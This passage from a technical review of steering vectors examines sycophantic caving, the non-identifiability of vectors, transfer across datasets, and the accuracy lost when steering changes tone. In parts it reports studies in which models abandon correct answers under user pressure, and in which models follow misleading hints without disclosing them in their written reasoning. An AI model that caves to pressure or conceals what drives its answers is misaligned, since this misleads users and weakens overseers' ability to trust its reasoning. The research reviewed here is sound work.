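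On Gemma they also tried the truthful direction from inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues' method. This raised accuracy both on the first answer and after the user's challenge, but left the rate of caving unchanged. These results are compatible because the rate is calculated only over questions that the model first answered correctly. Suppose the model gets 50 of 100 questions right and then abandons 20 of those answers, or 40%. If steering raises correct first answers to 60 and the model abandons 24, the rate is still 40%, but 36 correct answers remain instead of 30.

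Steering away from caving had the opposite effect, markedly reducing how often the model caved but changing first-answer accuracy little. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 and shared about a third of their 32 most informative heads. Genadi and colleagues conclude that accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on related but distinct mechanisms.

The different effects on behaviour are better evidence for this than the cosine similarity. Li's method trains its probes on single questions and answers, while the caving probes learn from whole conversations, and that alone could make the directions differ. Still, a vector can evidently make a model more accurate without making it stick to a correct answer. Caving also changes the claim that the user ends up with, so it is not simply a question of tone.

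A model can also resist pressure too much, because users are sometimes right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) treats giving in without good reason and changing an answer for good reason as separate directions. It explores the same kind of projection as StyliTruth to steer against the first without disturbing the second.

### Two unrelated vectors for the same style

If a model had one direction for a writer's style, two good methods of finding it should produce similar vectors. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which they don't. The task was to make Qwen3-4B-Instruct write a scientific paper's abstract from an outline, in the style of the paper's author, using three of the author's other abstracts as examples.

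They computed one vector for each author much as StyleVector does, by subtracting the activations for the model's own neutral abstract of each example paper from the activations for the real abstract. For comparison, they trained a network to predict a vector directly from the three abstracts.

The average cosine similarity between the computed and predicted vectors was between −0.03 and −0.05 in the three layers compared, about what unrelated directions would give. Yet a classifier attributed 34.5% of the abstracts to the right author with the computed vectors and 35.0% with the predicted ones, a difference of one abstract out of 203.

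The classifier could often guess the author from the topic, so it scored 31.0% even on abstracts written with no information about the author. It scored 53.2% on real abstracts. The vectors gained only seven and eight abstracts over the 31.0% baseline, and two unrelated vectors are more likely to match when both have little effect. Popp and colleagues also point out that the improvement might come from a general shift towards human-sounding abstracts instead of any one author's style.

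The two kinds of vector were also added at different sets of layers, the computed ones at layers 18 to 20 and the predicted ones at all 36. The predicted vectors scored 34.0% when added only at layers 18 to 20, which does not change the conclusion. Adding the computed vectors at every layer cut accuracy to 2.5% on a separate set of abstracts.

### Why a vector that works may not be the model's own

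Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why this can happen. They argue that a steering vector is not identifiable (the available observations are not enough to determine it), because many different vectors can have exactly the same effect on the output.

The proof replaces the layers after the steering point with a straight-line approximation. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each token's score for a small change in each entry of the activation. Steering with v at strength α then gives

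scores ≈ original scores + αJv

If some direction v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and the vectors v and v + v₀ produce the same output. We can add any multiple of v₀, so there are infinitely many such vectors.

Suppose an activation has two entries and only the first affects the output. Adding (1, 5) or (1, −0.2) then has the same effect, because both raise the first entry by 1. Yet the two vectors are perpendicular, since their dot product is 1 × 1 + 5 × (−0.2) = 0. If the model represents formality as (1, 0), both vectors will make its writing more formal, though neither is the direction the model uses.

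The proof depends on several assumptions. The layers must be smooth enough for the approximation, which is only accurate for small steering strengths. The prompts must be varied enough to reveal the trait, and steering must be able to affect the output. There must also be a direction in which changing the activations doesn't affect the later layers' output. J changes from prompt to prompt, so for two vectors to be equivalent everywhere, this must hold for the same direction on every prompt. A model has far more possible tokens than activation entries, so nothing guarantees that such a direction exists.

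Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that most of the activation space is ignored, but they measure how activations vary across 200 prompts, not how the output responds to changes in activations. If they took one activation per prompt, as their setup implies, the activations could vary along at most 200 of the thousands of directions, so the number of directions in use was bound to look small. They acknowledge that they have not checked whether the unused directions in their data are the ones J ignores.

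The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector usually made little difference to how strongly a classifier detected the trait, but it did change the output. In Qwen, the later layers clearly responded to the perpendicular vector. When it was as long as the steering vector, it shifted the token scores by 41 to 118 units, compared with 44 to 113 for the steering vector itself.

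The paper treats this shift as small because replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length had a bigger effect. Simple geometry also predicts a bigger effect from replacement. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so adding one to the other is a change 1/√2, or about 0.71, times as large as replacing one with the other. The reported ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama. Geometry alone doesn't explain Llama's lower ratios.

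One experiment on truthfulness suggests the opposite. When the test prompts resembled those used to build the vector, adding a perpendicular vector changed the truthfulness score by about 0.7 standard deviations, far above the paper's threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to a noisy classifier.

The experiments therefore give limited support for exact equivalence, but they fit the weaker claim that quite different vectors can change a trait by similar amounts while having different effects on the rest of the text. The author-style vectors also fit this claim, as do the trained vectors of Wang and colleagues, which had the same effect although their directions depended on the random starting point. For separating style from content, the weaker claim may be more worrying, because two vectors could make the writing equally formal while one of them also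 changes the facts.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a vector that reliably changes honesty or politeness can be used to control that behaviour, but that claiming the model represents honesty along the vector requires further evidence. This claim means that the model itself uses that direction to produce its answers. Further evidence could come from tests such as whether the vector affects only the intended concept and still works on different data.

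A probe can also classify well but steer poorly. In the study of caving, probes on Gemma's residual stream were up to 99.6% accurate, but steering with the residual-stream probe barely changed the rate of caving, which was 41.2% with steering and 40.7% without.

### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

Even if researchers found the model's own directions for truth and style, and the two were exactly perpendicular, steering along one could still affect the other. A step along one direction wouldn't change the position along the other at that layer, but later layers combine the two.

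Most current models rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, roughly by dividing the activation by its overall length. Suppose the activation is (0, 4), where the first entry is style and the second is truth. Its length is 4, so the next layer receives a truth signal of 4/4 = 1. If steering adds 3 to the style entry, the activation becomes (3, 4), whose length is 5, and the truth signal falls to 4/5 = 0.8 even though the truth entry is still 4.

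A later layer can also combine the truth and style entries. If it calculates ReLU(truth − style), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, an input with truth at 1 and style at 0 gives 1. With truth still at 1 but style at 2, the result is 0 and the truth signal is lost. *Parasite Features* (2026) therefore defines independence by what the model computes, so that moving along one direction must not affect the decision that the other controls. It adds that a model may normally offset such interactions, but a steering vector could push it outside the range where this works.

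A model may also have too few dimensions for all its concepts to have perpendicular directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts that a model has to represent in two dimensions. At most two of their directions can be perpendicular to each other, so changing one concept will affect another. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but they may have many more concepts.

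Measuring the effects directly avoids these problems. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) steered small language models with features from sparse autoencoders, one concept at a time, and used probes to measure the effect on the other concepts. Each feature changed its own concept as expected, but also significantly affected concepts that should have been unrelated. *How Far Can You Steer?* likewise measures the angle between two behaviour directions separately from the effect of steering one on the other, and examines whether the angle predicts the effect. The corresponding test for style and truth is to steer for each alone, at several strengths, and measure the change in both.

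## Whether the vectors work on new data and other models

A steering vector built from one dataset may capture quirks of that dataset as well as the intended trait. If REFLEX's vectors separate factual content from style, they should also do so on claims, prompts and models not used to build them.

### Four kinds of test

| What is new | What stays the same | Quirk the test could expose |
|---|---|---|
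| Examples from the same dataset | Labels, format, model | A vector that fits a few particular texts |
| The dataset | Task, usually the format | The habits of one website's writers, or one mix of labels |
| The task or prompt format | Model | A link to an answer letter, template or instruction |
| The model | Data and task | A peculiarity of one training run |

The base model's answers on LIAR-RAW show how a quirk can get into the vectors. Kong and colleagues gave the base LLaMA-2 three solved examples from another dataset, the last labelled half-true. The model then called 6,112 of the 6,168 LIAR-RAW training claims half-true. They attribute this to recency bias, a tendency to repeat the label of the most recent example.

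As a result, the base model's correct verdicts were nearly all on half-true claims, and its wrong ones were nearly all on true or false claims. A probe trained on either group of disagreement examples could do well by detecting the half-true label, without learning anything about facts or reasoning. New examples from LIAR-RAW wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would show the same pattern, but a dataset with a different mix of labels might.

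### New examples from the same dataset

The easiest test is also the one that most studies run, and they usually report an average. Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 how much an average can hide. In their two-option questions, a model gives each answer letter a raw score, called a logit. They measured how strongly it favoured the option with the trait:

m = logit(option with the trait) − logit(other option)

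They calculated m at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of that line is the steerability. If m is 0 at a strength of −1, 1 at a strength of 0 and 4 at a strength of 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait, which Tan's group calls anti-steerability.

If one question has a slope of 5 and another has a slope of −1, their average is 2, so the vector looks effective even though it steers the model the wrong way on the second question. In some of the datasets with low steerability, the questions formed two clusters, one with negative slopes.

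The bias towards particular answer letters, and a similar one for "Yes" or "No", explained much of this variation in some datasets and little in others. Correcting a model's initial preference for "A" wouldn't remove the bias, because it affects how far steering moves the answer.

### Warning signs in the activations

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for signs in the activations used to build a vector that could predict whether it would be unreliable. The thesis covers 36 two-option datasets and one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions.

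One sign of whether a steering vector will work is how well the individual pairs agree. Braun took the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, then averaged the results. For example, differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which points the same way, but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the average represents neither difference well.

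The other sign is how well the vector separates the two sets of activations. Braun projected every activation onto the line through the two averages and calculated

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

Here mean₊ and var₊ are the mean and variance of the positions for answers with the trait, and mean₋ and var₋ are those for answers without it. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With the same means but standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

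Datasets with higher agreement between examples or a higher d′ were more steerable and had fewer questions steered the wrong way. Adding data doesn't fix poor agreement, because the average vector can stabilize while the examples still disagree. With 150 pairs, most vectors already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector built from 500 pairs.

These results come from new questions in the same dataset, so they don't show whether either sign predicts transfer to another dataset. Both signs would also be harder to interpret in a comparison of two versions of a model. If fine-tuning makes every text more formal, the differences between the versions will all share a large component that reflects formality. The differences will then agree closely, and the two versions will be easy to separate, even if the vector contains nothing about truth. A low value on either sign would still be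 a reason to distrust an inference or knowledge vector, but a high value wouldn't show what the vector represents.

### A changed prompt

Tan's group also tested vectors under prompts that they were not built from. They added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system message (the standing instructions a chatbot receives) or before the question. They then compared the imported vector with one built under the new prompt:

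relative steerability = slope with the imported vector / slope with the native vector

If the imported vector has a slope of 1.5 and the native one has a slope of 2, the relative steerability is 0.75.

Vectors that worked under the original prompt generally worked under the new one, though steering was weaker on average. The rank correlation between steerability under the two prompts was 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, but the relationship was fairly weak (the correlation between the difference in behaviour and the relative steerability was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). Tan and colleagues consider even this weak relationship a problem, since people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

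Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, solved examples or the answer itself. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well on a standard test prompt. The prompt format evidently affected the vectors in ways that the test scores didn't reflect, which is roughly what we would expect from the non-identifiability argument.

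REFLEX has not been tested this way. Kong and colleagues left AVeriTeC out of their transfer experiments because its dialogue format was too different from that of the other two datasets, but that difference would have made it a more demanding test.

### REFLEX on another fact-checking dataset

The team applied vectors built on RAW-FC to LIAR-RAW and the reverse. The two datasets share the same task and three labels but differ in their claims and in the fact-checkers who judged them. In each run, the team steered the version of the model fine-tuned on the target dataset, so the vector also moved from one fine-tuned version to another.

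Kong's team used up to three kinds of vector for each transfer. The standard kind compares a base model with its fine-tuned version when both write explanations. In the mixed kind, only the fine-tuned version explains its verdicts. The last kind compares two fine-tuned versions and doesn't use the base model. The table gives the change in macro-F1 from each:

| Model and transfer | Score before steering | Standard | Mixed | Two fine-tuned versions |
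|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, RAW-FC to LIAR-RAW | 43.05 | +7.54 | +6.76 | +7.06 |
| LLaMA-2, LIAR-RAW to RAW-FC | 60.59 | −13.39 | −8.82 | −7.87 |
| Qwen-3, RAW-FC to LIAR-RAW | 46.73 | −1.61 | −1.45 | – |
| Qwen-3, LIAR-RAW to RAW-FC | 58.35 | −17.31 | −17.95 | −17.95 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of "up to 7.54" points. Only three of the 11 transfer runs improved, all with the same model in the same direction. The median change was a loss of 7.87 points, and the worst was a loss of 17.95. The paper's error analysis lists six drops across 38 experiments, the largest 1.17 points, but it excludes the transfer runs, where the smallest loss was 1.45 points.

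Kong's team attributes the pattern to the strength of the source, with vectors from high-scoring settings improving results on the target and those from low-scoring settings worsening them. The correlation between the source's score and the change on the target is 0.95 over the four standard runs and 0.88 over all 11. But all the high-scoring sources use RAW-FC and all the low-scoring ones use LIAR-RAW, so the correlation could reflect the choice of dataset rather than the strength of the source. The targets also differ, since a model that scores 60 on RAW-FC can drop further than one that scores 43 on LIAR-RAW.

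#### Where the gain may come from

The 7.54 points may have another explanation, based on the team's counts. After fine-tuning on LIAR-RAW, LLaMA-2 misjudged 1,304 training claims that the base model had judged correctly. The base model had given only 56 claims a label other than half-true, so at least 1,248 of those 1,304 claims were half-true. The training set has 1,336 half-true claims, so the fine-tuned model got at least 93% of them wrong.

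A model that almost never recognises half-true claims gets a low macro-F1, however well it handles the other labels. A vector that merely made the model output "half-true" more often could therefore raise the score considerably. A vector built on RAW-FC might have this effect, because the dataset has almost equal numbers of the three labels.

The published scores fit this idea. After steering, average precision on LIAR-RAW rose by 4.1 points and average recall by 3.6, but macro-F1 rose by 7.5. This can happen when precision and recall become more even within each label. For example, a label with a precision of 80 and a recall of 20 has an F1 of 32, while one with 50 for both has an F1 of 50, though precision and recall average 50 in both cases. Scores for each label would show whether this happened, but Kong and colleagues don't report them for the transfer runs. If it did happen, the vector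 corrected a bias in how the model assigned labels, rather than changing its factual knowledge or style of explanation.

#### Where the losses may come from

Some of the losses may have little to do with the data. The standard LLaMA-2 vector from LIAR-RAW, added at layer 1 with a strength of 1.5, reduced the RAW-FC score to 47.20. A vector built on RAW-FC itself, added at the same layer and strength, reduced it to 48.64. The other two LIAR-RAW vectors, added at layer 1 with a strength of 1, did less damage. Steering at the first layer seems to hurt this fine-tuned version's performance wherever the vector comes from.

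This can't account for all the failures. The standard Qwen-3 vector from LIAR-RAW was added at layer 15 and still cost 17.31 points.

#### Whether the team used labels from the target

Choosing the layer and strength with labels from the target dataset would make transfer look better than it is. Kong's team says it used the best vectors from the source dataset but doesn't say explicitly that it kept the same layer and strength. The heavy losses suggest that it did, because a new search would probably have found a less harmful strength.

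Labelled LIAR-RAW claims were still needed later, to establish that the imported vector was better than those built on LIAR-RAW itself. Without labels, someone with a new set of claims couldn't tell whether to expect a gain of 7 points or a loss of 17.

### A model that learned to explain, steering one that did not

The 7.57-point gain for the verdict-only LLaMA-2 on RAW-FC also came from a related model's vector. The explaining version, which supplied the vector, started from the same base model and was trained on the same claims.

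Results for the other datasets and for Qwen-3 were much smaller:

| Change in macro-F1 for verdict-only models | RAW-FC | LIAR-RAW | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, base against explaining version | +7.57 | +1.14 | −1.05 |
| LLaMA-2, verdict-only against explaining version | +8.38 | +1.14 | −1.12 |
| Qwen-3, base against explaining version | +0.02 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Qwen-3, verdict-only against explaining version | +0.43 | +0.04 | +0.37 |

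The median of the 12 results is a gain of 0.28 points. The largest gain, 8.38 points, came from comparing two fine-tuned versions, so the improvement doesn't depend on disagreement with the base model.

Kong's team suggests that explanations act as internal signals that activate reasoning. But before steering, the verdict-only LLaMA-2 scored below chance, which suggests that it gave some labels too often. Almost any change that evened out its answers could have helped. The verdict-only Qwen-3 started much higher on the same data and gained almost nothing from steering.

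### Whether the source or the target decides the effect

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested transfer more systematically, though for a different behaviour. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. The vectors were meant to make models mention the hint, and the main measure was the change in the share of responses that did.

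The team used four kinds of hint on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also used the Stanford hint on MMLU and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It tried every pairing of source and target among the four hints, and then among the three datasets.

Steering worked reliably only on Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. With the Stanford hint, steering raised the share of its responses that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Where steering worked, a vector imported from another model had an effect close to that of the target's own vector, with a correlation of 0.87 across hints and 0.97 across datasets. The imported vector's effect on the target correlated only weakly with its effect on the model it came from, at 0.11 across hints and 0.22 across datasets.

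Those high correlations are partly artificial, because Nguyen and colleagues tested imported and native vectors on the same questions and compared both with the same unsteered answers. If the unsteered model happened to mention few hints on those questions, both vectors would look more effective. When the team measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. They attribute the rest of the drop to the smaller samples, although their correction for sample size is imprecise for the four hints.

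The team also chose the steering layer separately for each source, which makes it harder to compare datasets. For Gemma-3 12B, the layers for the four hints ranged from 7 to 41, yet the vectors had similar effects when applied to the same hint. This suggests that the exact layer made little difference. But similar results from very different vectors could also mean that almost any steering vector makes the model mention the hint more often. Steering with random vectors would test this, but the team does not list this experiment.

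In REFLEX, only the vectors from RAW-FC raised LLaMA-2's score on LIAR-RAW by much, so the source of the vectors clearly mattered. Label imbalance would explain this, because vectors from LIAR-RAW could carry the same imbalance as the model they were meant to correct.

The study also shows that a vector can change individual responses in opposite directions. With the Stanford hint on GPQA, steering made 22% of Gemma-3 12B's responses start mentioning the hint and 16% stop, which gives the net gain of 6 points. For the hint presented as an unethical insider tip, 28% started and 9% stopped. A gain in macro-F1 can also be the net result of opposite changes in individual responses.

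### Other models

A steering vector from one model can't be used directly in an unrelated one, even if their activations have the same number of entries. Each model develops its own coordinates in training, so the tenth entry in LLaMA-2 has no particular connection with the tenth entry in Qwen-3. Researchers who report results for several unrelated models have normally built a new vector for each, so their results test whether the method works across models, not whether a single vector does.

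Tan and colleagues built separate vectors for Llama and Qwen and found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77 with the original prompts and 0.59 with the changed ones. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Nguyen's group found large differences between models, but the two findings are compatible because a rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, which could be similar even if one model hardly responds to steering.

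Kong and colleagues also tested their method on a third model, Mistral-v0.1. On RAW-FC, a vector from the base model and the explaining version raised Mistral's score from 42.03 to 50.91, while a vector from two fine-tuned versions raised it to 50.36. The method can produce large gains outside LLaMA-2, but here too most of the gain did not require the base model.

Vectors can transfer between a base model and its fine-tuned versions because these models share the same coordinates. REFLEX's "cross-model" transfers are of this kind. Minder and colleagues steered a base model into writing about cake baking, and the format and topic transferred but the false facts did not. This result is more informative about content and style than REFLEX's transfers, although the researchers did not score claims and style separately.

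### What a test of the separation claim would measure

REFLEX reports only verdict scores for its transfer runs, so we don't know whether the imported vectors changed the style of the explanations or made their claims more or less accurate. The paper's main comparison does include ratings of LIAR-RAW explanations, where misleadingness fell from 1.90 to 1.77, but those explanations were written with a vector built on LIAR-RAW itself. That vector had a macro-F1 of 43.61, while the imported vector scored 50.59.

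A convincing test would score accuracy and style separately on the new data. For accuracy, judges would check the claims in each explanation against evidence. For style, different judges would compare wording, order and tone without being told which claims were true. If the inference vector carries style and the knowledge vector carries facts, the results should look like this:

| Vector added on new data | Accuracy of the claims | Style |
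|---|---|---|
| Inference vector | Unchanged | Changes as it did on the source data |
| Knowledge vector | Changes | Unchanged |
| Random vector of the same length | Little change | Little change |

If the inference vector changed both columns, its directions for content and style would be entangled, even if the verdicts improved. If it changed neither column, it would reflect something specific to the source dataset.

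The verdict could interfere with this test, because an explanation of "false" has to make different claims from an explanation of "true". The researchers could avoid this by giving the steered and unsteered models the same verdict to explain. They would also need to choose the layer and strength using the source data before looking at any target labels, and to test transfer in both directions, since REFLEX gained in one direction and lost heavily in the other.

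Nguyen and colleagues' experiment is a partial template for such a test, because it measured whether the model followed the hint separately from whether it mentioned the hint. On MMLU, steering Gemma-3 12B with a vector built on the same dataset cut the share of hint-following answers that didn't mention the hint from 31% to 5%. The share of answers that followed the hint rose slightly, from 32% to 35%. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, a drop they would have missed by measuring only how often responses mentioned the hint.

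## What happens to accuracy when steering changes tone

If a steering vector encodes only style, it can make an answer warmer or more formal without making it less true. Testing this requires scoring accuracy and tone separately, because a single quality rating could fall due to a change in either one.

### Scoring claims and tone separately

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, used two such scores on statistical reports. They changed the model's instructions rather than its activations, so their results aren't evidence about steering, but the same scoring would work on steered text.

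A model received summaries of four invented studies and was asked what the data showed. One study had found a real effect. In another, response length explained an apparent effect. A third had plenty of data and no effect, and the fourth had too little data to show whether there was one. The instructions asked for a neutral reading, an honest one, a harshly critical one or the strongest positive case. Each combination of study and instruction produced 30 replies, for a total of 480.

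A judge model, which had the correct interpretation of each study, marked whether a reply's conclusion was wrong and whether its tone was more positive or negative than a neutral restatement. These are some of the results:

| Study and instruction | Wrong conclusion | Shifted tone | Hedge words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect, neutral | 0% | 0% | 4.6 |
| Real effect, harsh | 97% | 100% | 9.6 |
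| Effect explained by length, harsh | 0% | 83% | 5.1 |
| No effect, positive | 0% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Too little data, neutral | 3% | 3% | 6.8 |
| Too little data, honest | 13% | 7% | 1.6 |
| Too little data, positive | 100% | 97% | 1.6 |

Tone can change while the conclusion stays correct. When response length explained the effect, harsh instructions changed the tone of most replies but none of the conclusions. But the same instructions made the model dismiss a real effect almost every time.

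Balani and Panda define their second measure, a "tone-only" shift, as a change of tone in a reply that reaches the right conclusion. But they had the judge set the two flags independently, and 97% of the harsh replies about the real effect received both flags. The published rates therefore overstate how often tone changed alone. It would be cleaner to put each reply in one of four groups: no change, tone only, claims only, or both.

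In the study with too little data, most replies to the positive instruction correctly declined to report an effect, but confidently claimed there was none. This was false because the data were too limited to establish whether there was an effect, and the replies left out that uncertainty. Counting hedge words would not have revealed the error. Replies to the honest and positive instructions both averaged 1.6 hedge words, but the conclusion was wrong in 13% of replies to the honest instruction and in all replies to the positive one.

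### How much accuracy steering costs

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses in accuracy. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a plain description of a behaviour, generates examples with and without it, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find the internal features that differ between them. It then changes their values as the model runs.

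The team steered two Llama models towards 14 styles, such as "funny", "concise" and "educational and accessible", while the models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated each response on its coherence and on how well it showed the intended style.

| | Manner (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
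| Llama-8B, question only | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama-8B, manner requested in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama-8B, steering | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama-8B, steering and prompt | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama-70B, question only | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama-70B, manner requested in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama-70B, steering | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama-70B, steering and prompt | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

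Accuracy differed widely between tones, which these averages don't show. Steering Llama-8B to be educational cut its accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy was 32.2% for "funny" and 33.3% for "emotional", but 60.8% for both "concise" and "diplomatic". The larger model scored 62.0% when steered to be educational but only 36.3% when steered to be motivational.

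A score of 24.7% doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost its knowledge, because Sprejer and colleagues counted any response without a valid answer tag as wrong. If half the responses lacked a valid tag and half of the rest were correct, accuracy would be 25%, even though the model would do much better than chance when it answered. They report that missing tags strongly correlated with incoherent text.

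Prompting did not reduce accuracy, but it raised the manner score by only 0.20 points on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one. A method that barely changes tone is unlikely to reduce accuracy much, so a fair comparison needs prompting and steering to change tone by similar amounts.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, come closer to this. They compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with targets drawn from a list of 500 concepts. A judge model scored how clearly each reply expressed the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. These are the changes from the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model, in English:

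| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Learned vector with a gate, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Learned vector with a gate, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Here prompting had three times the effect of the difference of means and did less damage. The learned vector applied at all layers had a stronger effect than prompting, but its replies were less relevant. Yang's team also averaged 11 side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, bias and TruthfulQA scores. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had a worse average. However, the concepts include code and mathematics, so the study isn't specifically about tone.

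Results in English may also understate the risks of steering. With instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering with the difference of means expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, a benchmark later published as SteeringSafety, take a similar approach to safety. They steer a model to change one of three behaviours (bias, harmful output or hallucination) and also test ten others, including flattery, reasoning and belief in common misconceptions. For the steered behaviour, they measure how much of the possible improvement the method achieves:

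effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model avoids hallucination on 60% of questions and steering raises this to 80%, the effectiveness is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Siu's team average this over the three behaviours and report side effects separately. They tested five methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and that poor combinations had severe side effects. None of the three target behaviours is a tone, so the benchmark doesn't measure how a friendlier style affects accuracy.

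### Why accuracy falls

#### Too much strength

Accuracy may fall simply because the steering is too strong. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models as they summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. At strengths above 2, the models first invented facts that suited the requested property, such as good news for a positive summary. At even higher strengths, they repeated words associated with that property.

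Steering for sentiment produced invented facts much more often than steering for readability. This makes sense because sentiment is a poor example of pure style. A writer can simplify an article by choosing easier words, but may have to change the events to make a summary of a disaster cheerful.

Llama-8B's summaries kept stable quality scores when steered for sentiment at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. But those scores measure similarity to a reference summary, and a summary with one false name could score almost as well as a correct one. Braun's team identified the invented facts by reading examples, so we don't know the strength at which false claims first appeared.

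#### General loss of coherence

Steering can also damage a model's writing so badly that the model fails to reach a usable answer. Sprejer's team found that responses with coherence ratings near 1 were right only 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for those rated 5. The correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual responses was only about 0.30. They take this as evidence that steering disrupts the model's reasoning, although a hard question could also make a response both less coherent and less accurate.

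In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards six personas, including humorous, passionate and evil. Scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except one that made things up, even at steering strengths that made the models' ordinary replies incoherent.

The two studies may disagree because they used different steering methods. The answer format could also matter. Sprejer's models had to produce a paragraph of reasoning and a valid tag, so incoherent writing could get an answer marked wrong. Incoherence is less likely to affect the score on a test that needs only a letter, so such a test would miss damage that a reader of full answers would see.

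#### Overlap between style and truth

If the directions for style and truth overlap, reversing the vector should reverse its effect on accuracy. If steering instead damages the model generally, accuracy should fall in both directions. Yang's team reversed vectors at low strengths, where some steering had improved scores unrelated to its target. This removed those improvements or turned them into losses, which suggests that the concepts were entangled.

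At small strengths, the two causes can be estimated separately by steering in both directions. Suppose steering towards a warm tone lowers accuracy by 5 points and steering away from it raises accuracy by 1 point. The average of the two changes, −2, estimates the general damage. Half the difference between them, (−5 − 1)/2 = −3, estimates the effect of overlap. These estimates are rough because general damage may differ between the two directions. Izawa's group found that coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it.

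#### Lost hedges and evidence

Steering may also remove the parts of a text that keep its claims accurate. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared steered and unsteered answers from three models on 15 features of writing. It used Contrastive Activation Addition on 11 datasets, each covering a behaviour such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Of all combinations of model, dataset and feature, 86% showed a statistically significant change.

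Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the comparisons and more contradictory in 91%. Contradictions are a problem for accuracy as well as style, since two contradictory claims can't both be true. Steering reduced the evidence given for claims in 49% of comparisons and increased it in 33%. Formality fell in 46% of comparisons and rose in 30%.

These vectors targeted choices and attitudes, and steering with them also changed style. The study didn't test whether style vectors change facts, or check whether the claims were true. The writing changed even though the behaviour vectors were almost perpendicular to the vectors for the writing features at the middle layers, where the team steered. This fits the earlier argument that perpendicular directions can still interact in later layers.

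#### Telling the causes apart

None of these studies tested all four explanations on the same vector. The tests could look like this:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much strength | Steer at many strengths | The tone changes well before accuracy drops |
| Loss of coherence | Add random vectors that reduce coherence equally | Accuracy falls by the same amount |
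| Overlap with truth | Reverse the vector at low strength | Accuracy moves in opposite directions |
| Lost hedges or evidence | Put the hedges and evidence back by editing the text | The claims become accurate again |

### Whether steering can supply correct facts

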